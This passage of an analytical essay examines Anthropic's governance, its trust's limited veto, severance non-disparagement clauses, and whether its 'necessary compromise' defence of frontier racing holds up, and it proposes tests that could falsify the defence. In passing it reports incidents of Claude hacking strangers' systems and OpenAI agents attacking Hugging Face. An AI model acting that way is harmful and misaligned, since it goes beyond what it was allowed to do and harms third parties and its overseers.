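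If the founders wanted to release the model immediately, against the safety staff's advice, and the seventh director agreed with them, the trust could replace all three of its own directors and still lose the vote four to three. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees cannot make the board's everyday decisions. They can replace directors instead, but he doubted that they could always replace enough of them. The prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

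The trust can veto a release only if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway. The policy then requires both the board and the trust to approve the release. Sharma asks who would make sure that management had obtained both approvals before going ahead, and how the parties would settle a disagreement. The board could also remove the veto by amending the policy, which it can do after consulting the trust. In other cases the trustees could demand an outside review, advise against the release or object publicly, but they could not stop it.

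OpenAI's rules are stronger on this point. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business. It may be reluctant to use this power because many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board, but Anthropic's trust has no general power to halt a release.

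### The severance agreements

If the founders, the seventh director and the company's lawyers all approved a dangerous release, the public would probably learn of the danger from an employee. It therefore matters that Anthropic once paid some departing employees not to criticise the company, through a non-disparagement clause in their severance agreements. Some agreements also prohibited the former employee from revealing that the clause existed.

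OpenAI's similar non-disparagement agreements became public in May 2024 and caused a scandal. Around the start of July, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had used such agreements too. An Anthropic co-founder replied on the forum that the company had included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default, but had recognised that this conflicted with its mission and begun removing them in June. He said people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone raising safety concerns. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had never threatened to take back stock that employees had already earned.

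The co-founder also said some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose the clause. But former employees said the ban on disclosure was explicit, and at least one had asked for a change and been refused. If they are right, the company's public account of the agreements was misleading as well as late.

Anthropic fixed the main problem. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Jacob Coxon's public resignation in 2026 suggests that people can now leave and criticise the company. But Anthropic began removing the terms only after OpenAI's caused a scandal, and neither the board nor the trust is known to have objected to them before then.

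### Insulated from investors, dependent on founders

The best argument for this structure is that most of the financial pressure on Anthropic comes from people who now have almost no votes. An activist investor cannot replace the board for being too cautious, and no rival can buy the company without the founders' agreement. Amazon and Google, which earn money when Anthropic uses more computing power, mostly hold non-voting shares. When Amodei delayed the company's next main training run in November, shareholders who disliked the decision could sell their stock but not reverse it.

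Founder control is also common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is better than most in one respect, because the founders cannot choose a majority of directors on their own.

Protection from shareholders helps the mission only if the founders are more careful than shareholders would be. Anthropic's leaders made the disputed decisions about the frontier, the promise to pause and Gulf money, and there is no sign that shareholders forced them to. The founders could choose badly without being greedy. They may sincerely believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, and this structure gives outsiders few ways to correct them if they are wrong.

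Anthropic could have protected itself from investors without giving the founders so much power over the trust. It could have left the fourth seat entirely to the trustees and given them the right to hold back any model while outside experts examined it. Neither change would have given public shareholders more influence.

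## The argument that these were necessary compromises

Anthropic's leaders and staff have defended most of the disputed decisions with versions of the argument that powerful AI is coming anyway, that the world is safer if careful people help to build it, and that those people have to do what it takes to stay competitive. Amodei reasoned this way about Gulf money, and Kaplan about the promise to pause. Parts of the argument are sound, but it holds only if Anthropic's influence does more good than its competition does harm. Anthropic's best-documented influence on other companies dates from before it had a leading model.

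Written out in full, the defence has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. It is better to have careful people at the frontier than to leave it to others.
3. A company cannot stay at the frontier without huge amounts of capital, paying customers and working relations with governments.
4. A careful company at the frontier does more good through its influence than it does harm by taking part.

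If all four are true, a company that turns down money or contracts on principle may avoid moral compromise but make a catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic's staff usually make this case in more positive terms. An employee who joined in 2021 wrote that he saw, and still sees, the company as "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity". A spokesperson told Nolan in November that Anthropic wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

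The AI safety researcher known as davidad, who is outside Anthropic, made the argument more bluntly. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that in 2026 "racing is the right move, not just for profit" but also for the prospects of most people now alive. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed davidad's opening point, that voluntary slowdowns no longer looked like steps towards an international agreement, and added, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point."

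### Whether powerful AI was coming anyway

Anthropic's founders helped make the first premise true. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, he, three other future Anthropic founders and other colleagues published a paper showing that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. The paper gave any company with enough money a reason to train larger models.

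Few companies were trying to develop large language models at the time. Critics drawing on journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI say that even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research could not persuade executives to invest much more in language models. Google sped up its work only after ChatGPT came out. One of these critics guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

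That figure is a guess, and the employee who joined in 2021 says in his experience Hao is not a reliable source on Anthropic. The history is also more relevant to the founders' years at OpenAI than to their decision to leave. By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and had published the methods behind it. Anthropic's competitors would continue their work even if Anthropic closed tomorrow.

But even if powerful AI will arrive "whether or not Anthropic takes part", Anthropic could still bring the date forward. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so a company that speeds up AI's arrival does real harm. The fact that one company can't stop AI also doesn't mean that nobody can. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round, made this point on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast *Manifold* in April 2026. He said that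 companies could probably have made money from human cloning, but "we just didn't do it", and that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a lot of deliberate work. Anthropic itself assumes that something similar is possible for AI when it campaigns for a joint slowdown.

### One more strong competitor

Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and told Hsu about a plan its co-founder Demis Hassabis once had. DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the lead to make the situation safer. According to Tallinn, the plan stopped working once OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and xAI. Talent and ideas move between companies, so none of them gets far ahead of the rest.

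This is a serious problem for the claim that another careful company at the frontier helps. Each new competitor may be more careful than the last and still leave everyone with less time. Anthropic can fairly answer that OpenAI had already spoiled the plan, and that with OpenAI and xAI in the race, nobody would have a comfortable lead today even if Anthropic had never existed. A fourth competitor probably adds less pressure than a second one did. But Anthropic is now often the company that others have to beat, so its contribution is hard to treat as marginal. Its pacing programme is in effect an attempt to recover the spare time by agreement that Hassabis hoped to get by being alone.

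One forum member offered a better defense. He argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main effect is that AI gets built by people who worry less. Any slowdown would be a smaller effect, and he thought people sacrifice far too much for small delays. This would be persuasive if Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have built AI elsewhere. Some would have, but others joined because the company's reputation made the work seem acceptable, and without Anthropic they might have stayed out of frontier development. Nobody has good figures on how many belong to each group.

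How close a careful company needs to be to the frontier depends on its purpose. For safety research, it needs a capable model that its own staff can train and examine internally. Anthropic had one in 2022 without selling anything. A model six months behind the best would still be far more capable than anything researchers had a year or two earlier, and most of what they learned from it would probably apply to the best models too. To put commercial pressure on rivals, a company has to be close enough that their customers might switch. Neither purpose obviously requires being first, though Amodei thinks a company in the lead can exert more pressure.

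### What staying competitive can excuse

Frontier development is clearly very expensive. Tallinn, who would like the race to stop, agrees with Anthropic that a company cannot slow it down alone. He told Hsu that a company that tried would simply drop out while the others carried on.

The problem arises when the company uses this general truth to justify a particular act. Mowshowitz objected that citing less careful rivals would become "a basically universal excuse to go forward" whenever holding back was expensive, however risky the step. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November, but that is probably too short to count as an extended pause.

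His objection can be made more exact with some invented numbers. A careful company is useful at the frontier only because it behaves differently from whoever would replace it. Suppose its value is the chance that it stays at the frontier multiplied by how much more careful it is than its replacement. If a compromise raises that chance from 80% to 90% but removes a quarter of the difference in care, the company's value falls from 0.80 to about 0.68 (0.9 × 0.75). So it is not enough for a compromise to help Anthropic compete. After enough compromises of this sort, Anthropic would be no more careful than its replacement.

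Some people reject this kind of calculation altogether because they think it is wrong to impose a serious risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it, even if someone else would otherwise have done so. Mowshowitz thinks this position is reasonably strong. Anthropic's defence doesn't rebut it, because all of the defence's premises are about consequences.

Anthropic has not acted as if staying competitive justified everything. When it refused the Pentagon's terms in February, it risked billions of dollars and its standing with the US government, both of which it cannot do without, according to the defence. Its leaders evidently have limits, but those limits come from outside the defence's four premises, which set no limit on what Anthropic may do to stay competitive.

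Some employees have set their own limits. The one who joined in 2021 wrote down conditions under which he would resign, and decided not to count his pay or the donations he had pledged as reasons to stay. The conditions include a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. After the February rewrite, another forum member asked him what could still count as a violation if the company changed the policy whenever it became too burdensome. Written limits help to keep a person honest, but a limit based on the policy weakens if the company weakens the policy.

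### Evidence for a race to the top

The fourth premise needs evidence that other companies and governments behave better because Anthropic is there. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's own review of its policy lists two main results outside the company. The policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and the idea later became part of state law through California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

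OpenAI and DeepMind published their frameworks after Anthropic's, but they had another reason to publish. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out such policies. Anthropic's staff had been promoting the idea to British and American officials, so the company may still deserve much of the credit. If so, it succeeded by persuading officials, who then pressed the other companies, whereas in the race to the top as Anthropic usually describes it, the pressure comes from customers.

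The timing also weakens the defence. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, when its best model was substantially weaker than GPT-4, so it did not need to lead the market to be imitated.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a similar case. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had already drawn attention to the field while he was at OpenAI. A researcher who supported teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to AI safety, noticed a surge of interest in interpretability in 2021, when Anthropic had nothing to sell. This is good evidence that Anthropic's founders can influence other researchers by publishing, but no evidence that they needed a large business to do it. A large business can, however, pay for more research.

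Companies also make some improvements without another company's example. When Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed its first users in 2023, their complaints led Microsoft to retrain it. Anthropic's example has not always been enough to bring rivals up to its level, even where customers notice faults. Anthropic has published its prompt injection figures for more than a year, but most competing models still did far worse in September's tests.

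If rivals copy Anthropic when it tightens its rules, they may also copy it when it loosens them. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception to its rules in case competitors were less careful. Six months later, OpenAI revised its own framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could easily have thought of this by itself, but anyone who credits Anthropic with OpenAI's first framework should, on the same sort of evidence, give it some of the blame for that clause.

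The effects of the 2026 rewrite are less clear. Mowshowitz expected it to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also thought that breaking promises made future agreements harder, both between laboratories and with governments. That matters more to Anthropic than to most companies, since it now wants its rivals to join an agreement to slow down. Yet *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina 2026) reported that OpenAI published its loss curve in November and Anthropic followed in December, which looks like a small race to the top led by OpenAI.

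Anthropic's record on legislation before 2026 was mixed. In 2024 it lobbied to change SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. It wanted to remove most of the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had happened, and argued that nobody yet knew what good safety practice in AI looked like. Critics answered that regulators of aircraft and medical devices do not wait for an accident before they act. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support after lawmakers amended it, and the governor then vetoed it.

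The bill was modest to begin with. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's figures it would not have applied to most of the Claude models released in 2026. Amodei later opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, but wrote that regulation should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". Anthropic now asks for considerably more. Still, it has used its influence over legislation to weaken laws as well as to strengthen them.

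The race to the top may work best in competition for staff. Tallinn told Hsu that leaders who acknowledge the danger find it easier to recruit, because many talented researchers take it seriously. He saw some evidence of this in the billions that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had paid to attract researchers. If he is right, a careful company can force its rivals to care about safety, or at least to talk about it. Tallinn noticed that leaders might only be talking, and said that outsiders should be a little unsure why any AI leader speaks about the risks.

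### Jaan Tallinn and others who were offered the bargain

Tallinn has long been on both sides of this argument. He began to worry about AI after reading the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he met in 2009, and later invested in AI companies, hoping to steer them. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei approached him for money in early 2021, and Anthropic went on to make him a billionaire. He told Hsu that he turned down a board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks.

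In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Jaan Tallinn said of his approach, "I want to displace money that doesn't care," but he had already decided that "Plan A failed". He said people in the industry were worried in private but in public tried to avoid any step that would address the problem.

Tallinn has since defended his investments on different grounds. He wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not have stopped Anthropic. His returns pay for donations to AI safety, and because AI investments do best if AI advances quickly, he would have the most to give when safety work most needed the money. He had doubts at the time and discussed them with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

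This is a reasonable defence of an investor, but it doesn't help Anthropic much. If the founders could have raised the same money elsewhere, Tallinn's investment displaced very little. He also doesn't claim much influence. He told Hsu that he played no direct part in Anthropic's decision that spring to delay releasing its Mythos model, and that he could not make a company do something it didn't want to do. That leaves the plan to profit from AI and give the money away, which works equally well whether or not Anthropic makes the world safer.

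Tallinn also accepted as fair one criticism based on functional decision theory, which holds roughly that people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. A single worried investor can truthfully say that his money makes no difference, but if a hundred invest on that reasoning, together they may fund a good part of the AI race. Much the same argument applies to AI companies, each of which can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it.

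Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known in the same circles, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He has said that he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic, a concern that applies to many of the people best placed to judge the company, including its employees. He did not rely on functional decision theory, because he finds it too unclear to apply to real people.

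Others outside the company accepted the compromises and came to regret it. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 he could worry less because the company would not push the frontier. When that assurance lapsed, the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced it, and "that too has caved", he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. His colleague Oliver Habryka agreed with Anthropic that the old policy was unworkable, but concluded that the company should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, while Coxon left the industry altogether.

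Tallinn has moved in the same direction. He once hoped to make AI safer by investing in careful companies, and now he looks to governments to restrain them. In April he told Hsu that the Mythos delay was the first serious counterexample to the view that AI companies would not regulate themselves, and he hoped it would ease the pressure on the others. By December he wanted a moratorium on training. He told the BBC that AI was helping to build more AI and that "that process needs to stop", though people could keep using existing models. According to Dina, he was encouraged by the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

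### Where the argument is strong and where it is only asserted

Good evidence supports the claims that others would build powerful AI without Anthropic and that frontier development takes a great deal of money, though the first claim does not mean that Anthropic has no effect on the speed of development. Most of the company's critics would grant both claims, but neither justifies very much, because a reckless company could also use them.

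The argument depends mainly on the claim that Anthropic's influence outweighs the harm of taking part. Its supporters can point to safety frameworks, published research and some useful laws, but Anthropic's releases also put pressure on its rivals, and nobody has a good measure of either the benefits or the pressure. Anthropic can fairly claim to have improved how the industry tests its models and reports on them, but the evidence does not show that this improvement was worth the time lost. The evidence is weakest for the years since Anthropic reached the front of the industry, when its compromises were largest.

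Anthropic's defenders mostly assert, rather than show, that the individual compromises were necessary. The company needed investors, but by 2026 it probably didn't need Abu Dhabi's money. It may have needed data from consumers' chats, but it would hardly have fallen behind by setting the data-sharing switch to "Off" by default. Preventing former employees from criticising it gave it no visible advantage over OpenAI. The Pentagon dispute suggests that the company has more room to refuse than its defenders tend to assume. It turned down the most powerful customer in the world, and nine months later it completed a record stock market listing.

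## How the argument could be shown wrong

Anthropic took Abu Dhabi's money and refused the Pentagon's terms, and the necessary-compromise defence can explain both. Defenders can say the company needs the deals it accepts to stay at the frontier, and is using the influence it has there when it turns one down. Neither choice is evidence for the defence, because the opposite choice would have fitted it just as well.

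Philosophers call a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Karl Popper, who made the idea famous, complained that some psychology of his day was not falsifiable. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, saying the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

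The defence rules out some conduct. It excuses only compromises that Anthropic needs, so an easily avoided one, such as turning data sharing on by default, counts against it. It also requires Anthropic to stop if its leaders no longer believe that they can make AI safe, which Amodei has promised to do. But he has not said what evidence would change his mind, and outsiders cannot observe what he believes.

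### The world without Anthropic

The defence's main claim is harder to test. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic's founders thought they could reduce the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". A direct test would require a comparable AI industry without Anthropic, and none exists.

Even small parts of the history are hard to settle. One forum member estimated about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone saw or heard about a demonstration of the first Claude, which Anthropic was holding back. If so, Anthropic's restraint in 2022 did much less to prevent a race than it appeared to.

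Rivals' safety frameworks raise the same problem, since government pressure could also explain them. Dubach therefore calls the race-to-the-top claim "harder to falsify than it looks" in *Two Anthropics*.

Amodei describes one mechanism that outsiders could check. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Anthropic could list the practices and dates, and others could look for changes at its rivals. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about a practice.

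Some numbers in the argument can never be checked. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if another company does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the 20-point gap, which nobody can measure because we can't run the future many times.

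### Three explanations of the same record

Motives are easier to investigate, because different motives should produce different patterns of conduct. A sincere company can still do more harm than good, so evidence of sincerity would not prove the defence right. But to accept the defence, the public has to trust Anthropic's judgement about which compromises are necessary, and evidence about its motives is relevant to whether they should.

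The first hypothesis, *sincere compromise*, is that Anthropic's leaders put safety first and give ground only where they must. The second, *marketing*, is that safety is a way to sell the product. Trent (2026) puts this bluntly in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that it "is called 'existential risk.'" The third hypothesis, *bent belief*, is that the leaders believe in the mission but self-interest influences what they think it requires. Thompson's argument that Anthropic's faith in its own safety commitment gives it licence to favour its business is an example.

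| | Sincere compromise | Marketing | Bent belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly refusals | Some, even where few people would hear of them | Only where the publicity is worth more than the loss | Some, but rarely where refusing would cost the company its lead |
| Timing of policy changes | Rules tighten as well as loosen when they begin to bind | Rules loosen just before they would cost money | Rules loosen at the same moments, for safety reasons the leaders believe |
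| Disclosure against interest | Much the same for every audience | Only what the law requires or what helps sales | Frank about the technology, less so about the company's part in the danger |
| Conduct when no one is watching | The same as in public | Private documents treat safety as a sales matter | Private documents argue from the mission and reach the convenient answer |

Timing is the weakest part of the case for sincere compromise. Anthropic relaxed a security standard, and later removed a research threshold, when each looked likely to bind soon. The timing could be innocent, since people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the bar for changing rules in response to "a pending event" should be much higher. Mowshowitz thinks companies must sometimes make real sacrifices to follow a rule they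 have come to consider dumb, because otherwise the rule doesn't bind them.

Anthropic does fairly well on disclosure compared with its competitors. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, a common problem in the industry. But Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how models compare and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

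Anthropic has been less frank in other settings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers' systems. Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not a sign of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. So8res adds that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject, then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A month later, Anthropic warned investors of existential risk.

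Leaks and lawsuits offer the closest view of how a company behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. In private emails to the Pentagon, which came out in court, Amodei defended the same two restrictions he defended in public. In a leaked memo, he justified taking Gulf money by the need to stay at the frontier and admitted the moral downside. Neither the emails nor the memo reads as if he privately regards safety as a sales pitch. But because the memo's conclusion matched Anthropic's financial interest, it fits the explanation that this interest distorted his beliefs at least as well as it fits sincere compromise.

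A leak in October is harder to interpret. Anthropic had shared a draft federal AI bill with a few congressional offices, and a copy reached the press. According to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the draft translated the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted.

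Cimino had a point, since Anthropic had said in June that federal law could override state rules on the specific safety matters it covered. Amodei's November support for stronger state laws came after the leak and the criticism, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been in September.

### Why the cost of a refusal is not enough

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an expensive act can reveal something hidden. Employers who cannot see how able an applicant is can learn about it from a degree, even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. If everybody could get one equally easily, employers would learn nothing from it, however high the fees.

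An expensive refusal is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have had less reason to refuse. An insincere company in Anthropic's position would have risked the same contracts by refusing the Pentagon and won the same admiring headlines, but a sincere company would also have valued the two restrictions themselves. The larger the likely loss compared with the value of the publicity, the harder the refusal is to explain without that extra motive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the general problem "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send the signal without doing the good deed behind it.

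A 2023 brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. This is the Helen Toner paper that figured in the dispute on OpenAI's board. It distinguishes four kinds of cost: a public promise that ties a company's hands, money spent up front, costs that continue into the future, and costs that the company may later recover. The brief counts Anthropic's delay of the first Claude among the costs that continue into the future.

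Anthropic's promise to pause belongs in the first category. Such a promise is informative only if breaking it harms the company, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it withdrew the promise. Anthropic did lose the trust of some safety researchers, which is a real harm, but evidently one it could withstand.

Amodei answered Calvin with his own list of acts that he said were good for safety and very costly. They included supporting California's SB 53, filtering biology requests aggressively, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's complaints. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, which the public could not easily see, forced Anthropic to act as it did. If the company had no choice about an act,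 that act is not evidence of its commitment to safety.

Even a signal that is accurate now may not stay accurate. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post did not expect Amodei to announce a fake pause now, because he would lose valuable trust for a small gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. Any company that still needs its reputation has a reason to behave well, whatever its motives. Its good conduct today is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave when the temptation is greatest.

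### The cases side by side

The last column below is a judgement about which hypothesis makes the conduct least surprising.

| Case | What Anthropic promised or said | What it did | What it cost or earned | Kind of gap | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | It shouldn't race ahead | Held back in 2022, then competed for first place | Lost an early lead, later gained the top ranking | Conduct at odds with a stated value | Bent belief |
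| Promise to pause | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Removed the promise in February 2026 | Gained freedom to continue, lost some trust | Commitment rewritten | Bent belief or marketing |
| Mythos Preview | Too dangerous for general release | Withheld it in April, sold a guarded version in June | Lost about two months of wider sales, gained attention | None | Sincere compromise, weakly |
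| Industry slowdown | The world needs the option to slow down | Kept automating research, delayed one training run | Lost at least six weeks on that run | Conduct at odds with a stated value | Bent belief, weakly |
| Compute and listing | It would balance profit against its purpose | Committed $900.9 billion and went public | Gained capacity and capital, took on pressure to grow | Known risk accepted and disclosed | None clearly |
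| Gulf money | Democracies must lead in AI | Took money from Abu Dhabi and Qatar | Gained capital, some of it replaceable | Conduct at odds with a stated value | Bent belief |
| Pentagon | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Kept both restrictions under threat | Risked billions, gained goodwill | None | Sincere compromise |
| Consumer chats | No training without users' agreement | Asked again with the switch already on | Gained training data | Commitment rewritten | Bent belief or marketing |
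| Insecure agents | Attack rates should be much closer to zero | Widened access and published its attack figures | Gained customers, supplied critics with evidence | Known risk accepted and disclosed | Mixed |
| Corporate control | The trust would choose most directors | Made one of those seats depend on the founders' consent | Gained more control for the founders | Commitment rewritten | Bent belief |

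The rows are not equally important and several overlap, so counting them would not show whether the argument is right. Someone who thinks consumer privacy has little to do with safety could drop the privacy row.

Anthropic's conduct should be compared with its rivals', because conduct shared by the whole industry is weak evidence about any one company. Calling for a slowdown is one example. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and several co-founders had signed the July statement on pacing, but so had the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI leaders as coming to agree that a slowdown may be needed but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Training on consumer chats by default was also normal in the industry.

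Anthropic stands out most in the Pentagon case, where OpenAI signed a deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Even there, the difference is limited. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, praised Amodei's refusal but pointed out that the military was using Claude for targeting before and after it. The Council on Foreign Relations noted a report in June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

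Both companies have also delayed training. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had described a two-week training pause after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's delay was three times as long and, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), followed no particular incident. That makes it the stronger signal, though Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, too late for the news to reduce the money raised by the listing. OpenAI has done better in other areas. It published its loss curve first and has a safety committee that can halt a release.

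### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule combines evidence that points in different directions. A person starts with the odds of one hypothesis against a second, then multiplies them by how many times more likely each piece of evidence is under the first than under the second. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose someone thinks sincere compromise and marketing are equally likely, and leaves bent belief aside for now. They judge that a sincere company would have refused the Pentagon with probability 0.6, and a marketing-driven one with probability 0.2. The refusal is then three times as likely under sincerity. They also judge that a sincere company would have dropped the pause promise with probability 0.5 and a marketing-driven one with probability 0.9. The new odds are:

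1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.67

Odds of 1.67 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.67 ÷ 2.67, or about 62%, that Anthropic is sincere.

Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If a marketing-driven company would have refused with probability 0.5 because the publicity was so good, the probability of sincerity falls to 40%. If the starting probability of sincerity is only 25%, the original figures for the evidence raise it to about 36%.

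Bringing back the third hypothesis changes the result more. If all three start equally likely, and a company with bent beliefs would have refused the Pentagon with probability 0.5 and dropped the pause with probability 0.9, then bent belief comes out at about 48%, sincere compromise at 32% and marketing at 19%. The evidence against marketing is as strong as before, but it mostly raises the probability of bent belief, which the first calculation left out. People who argue only about whether Anthropic is sincere or cynical also leave it out.

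The method also assumes that, for a given motive, neither decision affected the other. This is doubtful because Anthropic announced both in the same week. Readers can use the calculation to find where two people disagree, though not to determine the company's motives. If two people accept the same facts but reach different answers, they must differ on the starting odds or on how an insincere company would behave.

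### Tests that Anthropic could fix in advance

Most of the evidence so far comes from people interpreting conduct after the event, when each side can choose its examples. A reader of one long attack on Anthropic objected that good criticism should name a standard and compare companies against it. The company's defenders should do the same. A test is more convincing if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as failure.

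Anthropic could state how much revenue it would give up before releasing a model that its safety staff wanted to hold back, for example 10% of a year's sales. If it then released such a model to avoid a smaller loss, it would have failed its own test. Amodei wrote in September that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", but Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure. It could reasonably object that a government or large customer that knew the limit would know how hard to push. In that case, it could give the figure to outside evaluators, who would publish it after a decision.

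Anthropic could also let outsiders judge when it must stop. Parts of this arrangement exist, but METR's evaluators cannot halt anything, and Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether its policy requires a delay. Holden Karnofsky has said he keeps a private document on the circumstances that might call for a unilateral pause. Publishing that document would help, even if it were not binding.

Without such conditions, Anthropic's defenders can always postpone the test. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause, using its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If this is the plan, racing now is no evidence against the company's sincerity, and the public won't find out whether it will pause until very little time is left.

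Others have proposed firmer arrangements. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, suggests that all frontier developers pause certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Williams and Freund wanted a minimum budget for safety goals, which outsiders could verify more easily than a promise to try hard. They also suggested that Anthropic commit to working with outside reviewers, to give suitable organisations a reason to form.

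A simple rule is easier to judge than a broad one. Amodei has committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check the dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if Anthropic kept observing this wait as AI took over research, it would push back full automation of that research by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week training delay, which made the headlines, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

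Anthropic could test its claim of a race to the top by publishing predictions about its rivals. For example, it could name a new safety practice and predict that at least two competitors would adopt it within a year. To separate its influence from pressure on the whole industry, it could take ten minor practices, publicise five chosen at random, and wait six months before publicising the rest. If rivals adopted both groups at the same rate in those six months, Anthropic's example would have made little difference. The practices would have to be minor, because it would be wrong to keep an important safety method quiet for an experiment. Ten practices are a small sample, but even a rough result would be better evidence than today's anecdotes. Anthropic does not seem to have published such predictions.

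The defence assumes that a company which slows down alone will fall behind. Before the delayed training run begins, Anthropic could predict how much ground it expects to lose to competitors during the six weeks, and say how it will measure the loss. If it lost much less than it predicted, it would have to explain why it could not delay longer.

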